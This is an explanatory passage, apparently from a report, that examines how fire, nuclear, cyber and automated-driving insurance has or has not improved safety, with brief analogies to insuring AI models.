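In Chicago, only 31 companies met all their obligations, according to Rough Notes, an insurance magazine. Many owners who had paid for cover found they had very little.

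The San Francisco fire caused a much larger loss than the Chicago fire. Crawford and Goh report that it wiped out all the profit the industry had made on fire underwriting since 1860. Most insurers survived, partly because they also earned money by investing premiums.

After 1835, insurers began selling policies in many cities through local agents, so that one fire would hit a smaller share of their business. They used maps that showed what each building was made of and how close it stood to others. They could also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. By the 1880s a company rarely covered more than $10,000 on one property, or even within one block, and twenty or more companies might insure a large building together.

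A limit on coverage per block helps an insurer only if few blocks burn. The Baltimore fire burned 86 blocks, according to the Richmond Fed, so a company with $10,000 of coverage on each would have lost $860,000. The San Francisco fire burned more than 500 blocks, and the same coverage per block would have led to a loss of over $5 million. So an insurer also had to limit its total coverage in each city.

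Low prices were another weakness. Suppose that once every 25 years a fire destroys a tenth of a city's insured property. That adds 40 cents per $100 of insured property to the expected annual loss. An insurer that leaves this out of its rates can undercut its rivals and look profitable for 24 years. Baranoff argues that competition did push companies to set their rates by short-term costs.

The National Board twice tried and failed to fix higher rates. Local boards of insurance agents succeeded in the 1880s, and Baranoff credits their higher, steadier prices with the better results in Baltimore and San Francisco. The boards also inspected property, and some charged owners more for defects such as missing fire doors and less for improvements. Customers disliked the price-fixing, and 19 states had banned it by 1906. Insurers got around the bans by publishing "advisory" rates. After the San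 Francisco fire, some states began to supervise insurers' joint rates rather than ban them.

### Making cities less likely to burn

An owner who makes a building fire-resistant also protects the neighbors, who pay nothing for it. Trout argues that an insurer covering most of a neighborhood gains more from this protection than any one owner does. But insurers that had spread their business to survive a city fire each covered only a small share of any one block, so each had less to gain from making that block safer.

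Acting together, fire insurers had a stronger motive and more power than they had alone. By 1875 the National Board's members collected more than 90 percent of the country's insurance premiums. After another large fire in Chicago in July 1874, insurers canceled fire cover in the city, as The Architecture Professor's *The Chicago Fire of July 14, 1874* (2020) recounts. This left the city's merchants with far fewer alternatives than a boiler owner had when one insurer dropped him.

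The Baltimore fire led the National Board to send engineers to inspect 55 large cities, at a cost of $183,635. The engineers studied the dangers in crowded districts and recommended improvements, including adoption of the board's model building code. Within 18 months of the first report, 43 of the cities had spent a total of $5 million on their fire defenses. St. Louis had acted on 55 percent of the recommendations within a year of its first inspection. In 1916 the board adopted a formal schedule for grading cities' water supplies, fire departments and other defenses, and insurers used the grades in setting local rates.

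The engineers probably helped cities decide what to fix, but the recent fires in Baltimore and San Francisco had already given cities good reason to spend the money. Baranoff credits better construction and firefighting with ending the great city fires. Insurers contributed to both, though it is hard to say how much.

Atkinson found that insured mills clustered along the canals of six New England factory towns had lower fire losses than isolated mills. Some directors of the mutual insurers feared that a single fire would destroy a whole cluster, but each mill had pumps and rooftop hydrants that could help a neighbor, and the mutuals had inspected the neighbors too.

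### Arson

Fire policies generally covered arson by a stranger but not by the owner. To the owner, a stranger's arson is a matter of chance, much like lightning. An owner who burns his own building chooses when it burns, and covering such fires would reward people for starting them.

Atkinson reported that in fifty years no member of his company had burned a mill for the insurance. The company had suspected that one fire was set for this reason, until an arsonist with no stake in the property confessed. Atkinson concluded that arson was less common than people supposed, but his members were carefully chosen manufacturers, so we can infer little from their record about owners of failing shops.

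Insurers could afford to cover arson by outsiders because the damage was usually limited. An arsonist had to go to the building and could normally attack only one at a time. Sprinklers also worked on deliberate fires as well as accidental ones, unless the arsonist had shut off the water.

### Fire and the seven conditions

| Condition | Factory mutuals, around 1900 | City property, around 1900 |
|---|---|---|
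| Frequent observable losses | Yes | Yes for ordinary fires; city fires were rare |
| Inspectable hazards | Yes | Partly, because neighbors mattered too |
| Codified safe practice | Yes | Increasingly, where cities adopted the codes |
| Bounded and largely uncorrelated damage | Mostly | No within a city; mostly yes between cities |
| Clear causation | Yes | Yes |
| Mostly accidental loss | Yes | Mostly |
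| Insurer leverage | Strong | Weak alone, strong together |

As with boilers, causation was easy because the policies covered the owner's own property.

Fire losses were sometimes correlated, but many were small, and insurers could study those to understand the hazard. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916) put the American average at 1,500 fires a day. Of the 1,927 fires that cost the insurer Boston Manufacturers anything in its first fifty years, 1,623 cost it less than $1,000. Only five seriously damaged two separately insured properties, but those five caused more than 15 percent of its losses. Insurers learned from small fires which doors, hoses and roofs failed, and fixing those also made large fires less likely.

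Distance also helped fire insurers survive, because a fire in Chicago did not burn buildings in Boston and a company could insure both. But a fault in a widely used AI model could affect customers in both cities on the same day, so an insurer would have to limit how much of its cover depended on any one model, much as fire insurers limited their cover in any one city.

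## Insuring nuclear power plants without a record of accidents

Boiler and fire insurers could learn from thousands of accidents. When American insurers agreed to cover nuclear power plants in 1956, they had almost none to study, and a single severe accident could have cost more than any loss they had paid before. Nuclear power is therefore a good test of whether insurers can make an industry safer when losses are rare and very large, and only a few companies can cause them.

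### What the Price-Anderson Act required

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. It directs liability to the operator. The operator's policy also covers others who may have contributed to an accident, such as the reactor's manufacturer, but not the federal government. The act also limits the total that victims can recover from the industry.

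*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress that relies heavily on the insurers' own account, describes how insurers formed a pool to supply the cover. Each member of the pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), takes a fixed share of the losses. The pool offered $60 million of cover when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million.

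Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must pay a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. Operators would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress would have to approve any payment above the combined limit of the two layers, and the act names no source for the money.

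Private insurers therefore bear only about 3 percent of the money the industry has promised. The coverage they offer has shrunk in real terms even as they gained experience, from an original $60 million, worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, to $450 million in 2019. But ANI's members now keep more of the risk themselves. They passed 69 percent of it to reinsurers in 1998 and 34 percent in 2019.

The law also weakens operators' incentives to prevent accidents. An operator whose reactor contaminates a city pays no more per reactor into the second layer than one with a perfect record. Losing its plant gives it a strong reason to be careful, but it would pay nothing for much of the harm to outsiders. In Trout's model, this means insurers could do a lot to improve safety.

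### How the insurers judge a plant

Arceneaux and colleagues write that insurers cannot assess nuclear risk from past losses and must rely on judgment. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) relies largely on the judgment of its own inspectors. According to *Engineering*, a page on ANI's website, the company's staff includes engineers, reactor operations specialists, and health physicists, who work to protect people from radiation. They inspect reactors, review operating incidents and planned modifications, and look at fire protection, emergency plans and radioactive releases. In *Engineering for Safety*, ANI says its engineers also recommend ways to make losses less likely or less severe.

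ANI uses the inspections to set an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's reports on plants and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. The evidence comes from John Gudgel's doctoral dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022).

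The correlations suggest that insurers can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one without waiting for an accident. ANI could have matched the NRC by reading its reports, but the match with INPO's index is harder to explain by copying because INPO usually keeps the index private. Neither correlation shows that surcharges made any plant safer.

The surcharges may be too small to affect safety much. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for its liability cover in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so a 20 percent surcharge would cost it less than six hours of sales. An operator would be unlikely to rebuild a cooling system to avoid that charge, though its managers might still dislike having to explain a bad rating.

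ANI also refunds part of the industry's premiums when losses are low. The refunds depend on the whole industry's record, so they do little to reward any one plant for being careful.

### What the premiums implied about meltdowns

In 1975 a government study known as the Rasmussen Report estimated that serious damage to a reactor's core would occur about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1981, P. L. Chernick and colleagues inferred from insurance premiums that insurers were assuming a rate of about once in 400 years, 50 times as high. Trout reports that a 1992 NRC study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. He takes this as a sign that insurers can price a rare catastrophe well.

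Dividing the part of the premium meant for serious accidents by what the insurer expects to pay for one gives the implied chance of such an accident per year. Suppose that half of the $1.1 million premium in 2025, or $550,000, was for serious accidents, and the rest was for smaller claims, expenses and profit. If a serious accident would use up the whole $500 million of cover, the implied chance is about 1 in 900. If it would cost the insurers $71 million, the implied chance is about 1 in 130. The estimate can therefore change sevenfold depending on the assumed size of the claim.

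Other features of the premium push the estimate up. Insurers add a margin for uncertainty, which is large when they have little experience. ANI also collects money that it expects to refund if losses stay low, and as the only seller of this cover it has no competitor to force its prices down. If the 1981 study used premiums set after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the estimate partly reflects what insurers learned from that accident rather than what they had foreseen.

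Premiums can also go on reflecting an early guess for decades. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial paper written before insurers had 20 years of nuclear experience, gives a formula for adjusting rates:

rate modification = (Aₙ + Aₑ × Z + Eₑ × (1 − Z)) / Eₜ

Aₙ and Aₑ are the actual loss ratios for ordinary and very large losses, Eₑ is the expected loss ratio for very large losses, and Eₜ is the total expected loss ratio. Z is the weight, from 0 to 1, that insurers give to their actual experience of very large losses. Suppose they expected a ratio of 0.33 for each kind of loss and set Z at 0.1. If ordinary losses came out as expected and there were no very large ones, the modification would be (0.33 + 0 + 0.297) / 0.66, or 0.95, so years without a disaster would cut the rate by only 5 percent.

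A rate is also hard to check against so few accidents. In 1,000 reactor-years, the insurers' rate of 1 in 400 predicts 2.5 serious accidents, and the Rasmussen rate of 1 in 20,000 predicts 0.05. Exactly one accident would be about four times as likely under the insurers' rate, so it would favor that rate, but not overwhelmingly.

Experience since then favors them less. At a rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, the country's 95 or so reactors would have a serious accident about every four years, yet none has had a meltdown since 1979. Arceneaux and colleagues cite an NRC estimate of 0.005 core-damage accidents a year for the whole country, or about 1 in 19,000 reactor-years. That is very close to the Rasmussen figure, though it is for plants with decades of safety improvements.

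The backward calculation from the 2025 premium gives an accident rate at least 20 times the NRC's. Insurers may think reactors are that dangerous, but it seems more likely that the method overstates the risk they see, and it may have done so in 1981 too. The insurers were probably right to distrust the Rasmussen estimate for the plants of the 1970s, but the evidence that they knew the true rate is much weaker.

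### Three Mile Island and the industry's response

Insurance did not prevent the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, the partial meltdown of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pool had insured the plant against claims from the public. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, the insurers had money available for their living expenses. They also replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families. In total, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of cover available.

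The pool raised its limit to $160 million that year and increased its prices only modestly. We would expect this if insurers had already allowed for such an accident. But they had also avoided most of its cost, because a liability policy does not pay for the operator's ruined reactor.

The accident badly damaged the industry's reputation, and the plant operators founded INPO that same year to police one another. INPO inspects plants, collects good practices and grades each operator, relying mostly on peer pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the operators, sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums.

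After the accident, the NRC began requiring reactor operators to carry insurance for cleaning up a damaged site. The minimum is now $1.06 billion. Only NEIL sells them this cover, so an operator that left INPO could lose its insurance and breach federal rules. This gives INPO far more power over operators than a boiler insurer had over owners who could go without cover.

Trout suggests that the contrast between ANI and NEIL shows the advantage of mutuals over shareholder-owned insurers, but the timing makes this less convincing. NEIL's forerunner dates from 1973, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, so operators were already insuring one another six years before the accident. In 1975, Congress also made them share the cost of large accidents. In a blog post, Aashish Reddy argues that this shared liability gave operators a strong reason to monitor each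 other and helped bring about INPO. It may have helped, but they did not set up INPO until the accident had shown them how much another operator's carelessness could cost them.

A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

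### Separating the insurers from the regulator

Every American power reactor has had private liability cover, federal inspection and, since 1979, INPO membership, so there are no uninsured reactors to compare with the insured ones. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants*, presents evidence that premiums are related to measures of safety. But safer plants should get lower premiums even if premiums have no effect on how plants are run.

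The NRC's own work after 1979 could explain the improvement without any help from insurers. In 1988 it asked every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, because earlier studies had found that some were cheap to fix. It now has a risk model for every operating reactor. It also studies "precursors," events that raised the chance of core damage without causing it. In the ten years to 2020, six of its eight categories of precursor became less common and the other two stayed level.

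The NRC can also revoke a license, which matters far more to an operator than a surcharge. Even INPO has relied on the NRC's authority. According to Joseph Rees's history of INPO, which Trout cites, INPO once brought about the removal of a plant owner's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Other scholars Trout cites think the industry keeps policing itself partly because it fears stricter regulation.

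Insurers very likely found some problems and got operators to fix them, but there is little evidence that they could have regulated the industry alone. Most of their leverage comes from federal law, and they have worked beside an agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that can close a plant. The NRC had not prevented Three Mile Island either, so a powerful regulator does not guarantee safety.

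| Condition | American nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Frequent observable losses | No, but inspectors can study faults and near misses |
| Inspectable hazards | Yes |
| Codified safe practice | Yes, mainly through federal rules and INPO |
| Bounded and largely uncorrelated damage | Bounded for insurers by policy limits, but not for the public; mostly uncorrelated between sites |
| Clear causation | Yes for a release of radiation; often not for a later cancer |
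| Mostly accidental loss | Yes, though the policies also cover sabotage |
| Insurer leverage | Strong, because the law requires the cover |

Precursors serve much the same purpose here as dangerous defects did in boiler inspection. An industry with few accidents can therefore use records of near misses instead, although in this case the regulator did much of the recording.

Policy terms also simplify causation. After a severe release, the insurers and the operator give up most of their usual legal defenses, so victims need to show only that the radiation harmed them, not that anyone was careless. That can still be difficult, because someone who develops cancer years later usually cannot tell whether radiation from the plant caused it. Research into genetic marks that might show the cause is at an early stage.

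### How nuclear plants differ from AI models

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, supports a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that borrows from Price-Anderson. But its 2026 paper, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns against copying the act wholesale. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known locations, run by a small number of companies and supervised by one federal agency. An accident at one reactor causes a single, local loss. Businesses have built AI models into millions of processes across the economy, with no shared regulator, and a defect in one model could cause thousands of losses at once.

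These differences matter most for insuring deployers, the businesses that use AI models. An insurer can send an engineer to every reactor in the country, but not to every office that uses a chatbot or a coding agent. The companies that train frontier models are much more like reactor operators, in that they are few and easy to identify. This is one reason proposals for compulsory cover modeled on nuclear insurance concentrate on them.

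Reddy points out that reactor designs were fairly stable and physics limited the ways they could fail, whereas frontier AI models change quickly and their failures are poorly understood. When an inspector returns to a nuclear plant after a year, the reactor will be much the same and most of the earlier findings will still apply, but a frontier AI developer may have replaced its main model several times in that period.

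Frontier developers also lack the separation between sites that protects nuclear insurers. ANI can have $500 million at stake at each of more than 50 sites because an accident at one is unlikely to cause an accident at another. If one company's model fails in the same way for all its customers, its insurer could face losses from all of them at once, as a fire insurer would if a whole city burned, even if the customers are spread around the world.

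## Whether cyber insurance improved computer security

Cyber insurance pays for losses from computer break-ins and failures, such as lawsuits after thieves steal customer data, or income lost while a company's computers are down. It resembles AI more than the other older cases do, because the risk comes from software that changes quickly and thousands of businesses share. American officials also hoped for years that cyber insurers would do much of a regulator's work.

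### Looking for the equivalent of sprinklers

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited 60 insurers, risk managers, engineers, academics and officials to discuss what was holding back the cyber insurance market. One insurer there estimated that about 25 percent of companies had a cyber policy (Department of Homeland Security, *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop*, 2012). The department hoped that insurers would find out which safeguards worked, require them, and charge less to customers who adopted them.

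The idea had appeared earlier in *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006), which described early policies that excluded losses from a failure to back up files, and argued that insurers could base premiums on what each company invested in security. Thomas Finan, who led the department's effort, told Congress in *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Risk Management* (2016) that he and his colleagues had taken fire insurance as their model and wanted the cybersecurity equivalent of sprinklers. After a series of workshops, he concluded that insurers were "not there yet".

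Jason Averill, a fire engineer at the 2012 meeting, had explained why the comparison with fire might not hold. Fires follow physical laws and their causes stay much the same from year to year, so past losses are a good guide to future ones. Arson accounts for only about 7 percent of American fires, and most arsonists are unsophisticated juveniles who damage one or two buildings. Hackers are usually skilled, keep changing their methods and can reach millions of computers.

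Insurers had good figures for one kind of incident, the theft of personal data. A 2002 California law required companies to report thefts of residents' data, and other states passed similar laws. The reports led to lawsuits, which gave companies a reason to buy insurance. The reports also gave insurers a record of how often such thefts happened and what they cost. No such law covered most other attacks.

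### Why insurers did little to prevent attacks

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that insurers helped companies cover the costs of computer attacks but did little to prevent them. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, had earlier written with Kenneth Abraham on the limits of regulation by insurance, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy.

One explanation is that insurers lacked information about attacks. Companies kept many attacks secret because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Even a complete record would soon have become outdated, because attackers changed tactics when their targets put up new defenses.

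Insurers also struggled to tell a secure company from an insecure one. Finding the weak points in a large network takes expert testing, so insurers relied on questionnaires. A typical question is whether the company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. A company can answer yes in good faith and still have old accounts without it. Finan reported in 2016 that insurers usually asked 20 to 25 questions, enough to screen out only the worst-prepared applicants.

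The low price of a typical policy helps explain this. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) represents American state regulators. Figures in its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) imply that an average primary policy, the first layer of a company's cover, cost about $2,500 in 2024. Hartford spent about half its premiums on inspecting boilers, but half of $2,500 buys very little expert testing of a network. Large companies pay far more, so insurers can afford to examine them more closely.

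Competition also discouraged insurers from inspecting customers' security closely. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and insurers feared losing business to less demanding rivals. Without close inspection, most insurers set premiums mainly by a customer's revenue and industry, so customers with better security got little or no discount.

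After a cyberattack on a company, its insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. These lawyers sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards failed, because people suing the company could obtain the record. Trout accepts that this happens and adds that some lawyers have kept investigators' findings from the policyholder. Atkinson's fire insurance company learned that lanterns and oily rags were dangerous by tabulating the causes of past fires. Where lawyers suppress similar records of cyberattacks, insurance may make security worse.

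The last part of the argument is that losses are correlated, because customers depend on the same few suppliers. Three companies provide more than 60 percent of the world's cloud computing, and each had a significant outage in 2025, according to the insurance journalist Martin Hinton in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). Schwarcz and Wolff note that insurers have responded by capping the cover they sell and excluding some of the worst events.

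### Pricing the whole market and pricing one company

Trout gives a more favorable account, based largely on loss ratios. Two worldwide attacks hit in 2017. WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet the American cyber market's loss ratio that year was 32.4 percent, lower than in earlier years. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Estimates of insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, or about 3 to 10 percent of that year's global cyber premiums, and early reports found no large rise in prices afterward.

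Trout concludes that insurers have priced the market's total risk fairly well, but he grants that this is little evidence of how accurately they price individual customers. Schwarcz and Wolff are mainly concerned with individual customers, so both sides can be right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 similar companies each pay a $20,000 annual premium. Half are careful and cost the insurer an average of $5,000 a year, and half are careless and cost it $15,000. The insurer pays out $10 million on $20 million in premiums, a comfortable 50 percent loss ratio. But a careless company that spent $6,000 a year to become careful would save the insurer $10,000 and still pay the same premium. Its only gain would be avoiding losses the policy didn't cover.

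The 2017 loss ratio of 32.4 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks. American insurers collected $2.25 billion in cyber premiums in 2019 and less in 2017. Even applied to the 2019 premiums, that ratio implies only about $730 million in claims from all causes, so most of NotPetya's $3 billion in insured losses must have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers abroad.

A much larger event could still come, just as fire insurers could look profitable for decades before a city burned. In 2023 the cyber insurer Coalition estimated that a once-in-250-years event would cost insurers $30 billion in the United States, about three times the market's premiums that year.

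### Merck and the war exclusion

The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and disabled computers at companies around the world. Almost eight months later, the US government blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck made the best-known claim for NotPetya losses, about $1.4 billion, under its property insurance. Several of its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from hostile or warlike action.

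A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a company far from any military action. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Property insurers therefore paid for a kind of attack they thought they had excluded.

Many cyber insurers now exclude attacks by foreign states more explicitly. This protects them from some very large losses but does little for security, because a company has no control over whether its next attacker works for a government, as it does over the quality of its backups, and it may not find out for months.

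### What caused the ransomware surge

Claims for ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays, rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as a sign that insurers understood the risk poorly. Trout blames the COVID-19 pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected connections, and argues that hardly anyone foresaw it.

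The timing suggests that the pandemic worsened a surge in loss ratios that had already begun. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens*, projected loss ratios for cyber policies sold at Lloyd's of London, including some legal costs, rose from 37 percent for policies that began in 2015 to 129 percent for those that began in 2019. If insurers sold one-year policies evenly through 2019, about two-thirds of that year's coverage had expired before the lockdowns of March 2020. For the pandemic alone to explain the rise, the remaining third would have needed a loss ratio above 300 percent.

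Trout also points out that loss ratios later returned to their earlier levels. In the United States, the ratio on standalone cyber policies fell by 23 points in 2022, to 43 percent. *First Hard Market Cycle in US Cyber Insurance Segment*, from the rating agency AM Best, attributes the fall to higher prices, stricter selection of customers and fewer ransomware attacks. Higher prices alone could explain most of it. Cyber premiums rose by 50 percent that year while the number of policies rose by only 4 percent, and if total claims had stayed the same, that would have cut the loss ratio from 66 percent to 44. The recovery therefore doesn't show that customers had become more secure.

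### Whether required safeguards reduce claims

Insurers came to agree on a few requirements. Trout names multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for signs of an intruder. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. The government also had an influence, taking a more active part after an attack on a major American oil pipeline, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

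These safeguards can remain useful even though attackers can adapt. Lauren Winchester, who runs cyber risk services at the insurer Travelers, said in late 2026 that ransomware gangs could use AI to find new ways in but mostly had no need to. In Hinton's *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (2026), she describes gangs still entering through vulnerable remote-access software or buying access from criminal brokers. If a company closes these routes, the gang may move on to an easier target. Her account implies that many companies have not closed them after more than a decade of cyber insurance.

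Insurers' own claims figures are mixed. The insurer Chubb reported that claims from its largest American customers fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies between 2024 and 2025. But the average claim rose from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, which Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) attributes partly to business interruption and lawsuits over data. These figures imply that the total cost of claims per 100 policies rose from about $33 million to $44 million. Among small and midsize customers, the average claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000.

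These figures compare one year's customers with another's, not companies that adopted a safeguard with similar companies that did not. Insurers can also improve their figures by turning away poorly protected applicants, as boiler insurers could by refusing bad boilers. Chubb and other insurers have a commercial interest in appearing to prevent attacks. An insurer could test a requirement better by imposing it on randomly chosen customers first and comparing their claims with those of its other customers.

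A larger collection of claims would not by itself show which safeguards work. Insurers pooled 69,683 claims from 2019 to 2025 for a study by the telecommunications company Verizon, according to Hinton's *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (2026). If, for example, 60 percent of companies with claims had a certain safeguard, that safeguard could be useless or very effective, depending on what share of companies without claims also had it.

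Some insurers now scan their customers' internet-facing systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. The scans are cheap enough for small policies and much better suited to the speed of attacks. The security company CrowdStrike estimates that attackers took an average of 2.3 years to exploit a newly found flaw in 2018 and now take about 10 hours.

An insurer's scans can come after attacks have begun, and they miss some weaknesses. In October 2026 engineers fixed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large majority of websites. Coalition, which scans its policyholders, could look for exposed servers and warn their owners. But Amazon had seen attackers trying to use the flaws four days before the fix existed, as Hinton reported in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (2026). Scans from outside a company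 also can't show whether its backups work.

We can't yet tell from loss ratios whether scanning reduces insurers' losses. At-Bay, an insurer that monitors its customers' security, had a loss ratio of 56 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025, worse than the market in both years, but it may have charged lower premiums or had bad luck. The loss ratio of another insurer, Starr, fell from 96 percent to under 4 percent between the same two years, a drop far too large for changes in its customers' security to explain.

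### Whether insurers encourage attackers by paying ransoms

Suppose it would cost a company $1 million to recover from an attack without paying the ransom, and the attackers want $300,000. If the attackers keep their word, the insurer saves $700,000 by covering the ransom. But unlike a fire sprinkler, which also protects the neighbors, a ransom endangers others by funding further attacks and encouraging other criminals. Most of the next victims will be uninsured or have a different insurer, so each insurer may have a reason to pay even if insurers as a group would be better off refusing.

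Uninsured victims also pay ransoms, so it is hard to tell how much insurance adds to the problem. GuidePoint Security, which negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that the share of its clients who paid fell from 50 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 21 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Many of these clients had cyber insurance, according to Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026). This is some evidence that insured victims don't simply pay up, but the sample is small (about six of 29 clients paid in the later quarter), and GuidePoint did not separate insured clients from uninsured ones.

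### Cyber insurance and the seven conditions

| Condition | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|
| Frequent observable losses | Frequent, but companies hide many of them |
| Inspectable hazards | Partly; better since insurers began scanning |
| Codified safe practice | A few agreed safeguards, with little proof of how much each one helps |
| Bounded and largely uncorrelated damage | No, so insurers rely on limits and exclusions |
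| Clear causation | Usually for the damage; often not for who attacked |
| Mostly accidental loss | No, apart from failures such as CrowdStrike's |
| Insurer leverage | Moderate over large companies, weak over small ones |

Domestic cyber insurers received 56,323 claims in 2025, far more than the number of boiler explosions in Hartford's early years, but having many claims was not enough to make insurers good at prevention. A boiler inspector who found a cracked plate knew what to repair, and the repair stayed useful, but cyber insurers often did not learn which safeguard had failed, and new methods of attack could make what they did learn obsolete. Hinton's *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (2026) reports that Kroll, a company that investigates computer break-ins, saw attacks rise in every month of 2026, partly because of AI that can carry out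 a whole attack.

In a 2026 survey of 1,202 people who buy insurance for American businesses, 82 percent of large businesses and 50 percent of small ones had cyber cover (Hinton, *Seventy Percent Now Buy Cyber*, 2026). The share among all small businesses is probably much lower, since the survey left out those that buy no commercial insurance. Insurers' power to demand safeguards has varied with the price of cover. It was greatest around 2021, when insurers had lost money and were raising prices quickly. By early 2026 American prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row, and a company that disliked one insurer's demands could more easily find another.

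## Insurance claims as evidence on automated driving

Cyber insurers received plenty of claims but often could not tell from them which safeguards worked. Car insurers have been better at this for decades, and their methods now supply evidence on the safety of robotaxis (driverless taxis) that is among the strongest for any AI product. Most of this evidence concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around five American cities.

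### How car insurers learned which cars were safer

Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for car owners in 1927, and other states followed. As a result, insurers received claims from careless drivers as well as careful ones, and enough claims to compare one model of car with another. Boiler insurers, by contrast, mostly saw boilers whose owners had chosen to pay for inspection.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' crash-testing body, dates from 1959. A sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, has pooled insurers' claims since 1972 and publishes the losses for each make and model. A crash test shows how well a car protects people in one kind of impact, while claims show what happens on real roads, where results depend on the drivers as well as the cars. In 2012 IIHS began a test in which a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Only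 three of the first 11 luxury models tested earned one of the top two ratings, and carmakers strengthened their designs.

Researchers also use claims and crash records to judge new equipment. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Those are about a quarter of all crashes, so the braking system could prevent about one crash in eight. A robotaxi replaces the whole driver, so its effect on every kind of crash matters.

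### What Swiss Re and Waymo found

Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Their first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Swiss Re calculated claim rates for human drivers from more than 600,000 claims on private cars that had driven 125 billion miles. The researchers adjusted these rates to the zip codes where Waymo operated, because cars in dense districts crash more often per mile.

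Human drivers had 1.11 bodily injury claims and 3.26 property damage claims per million miles. Waymo had no bodily injury claims and 76 percent fewer property damage claims, at 0.78 per million miles. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about four injury claims, with about a 1.5 percent chance of having none.

A second study, from December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin:

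| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |

The intervals here come only from the numbers of claims and treat the human rate as exact. The intervals for injuries are wide because there were only two claims, but even the low end is a large improvement.

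Waymo's cars are new, and newer cars have better safety equipment, so the second study also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference in claims.

Waymo still cites this study as its latest evidence from claims, although its cars have now driven more than ten times the distance the study covered. In July 2026 the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an American trade group, argued that insurers needed credible data on the frequency, cost and causes of claims, and on repair costs, before they could price automated miles differently from human ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

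### What a liability claim measures

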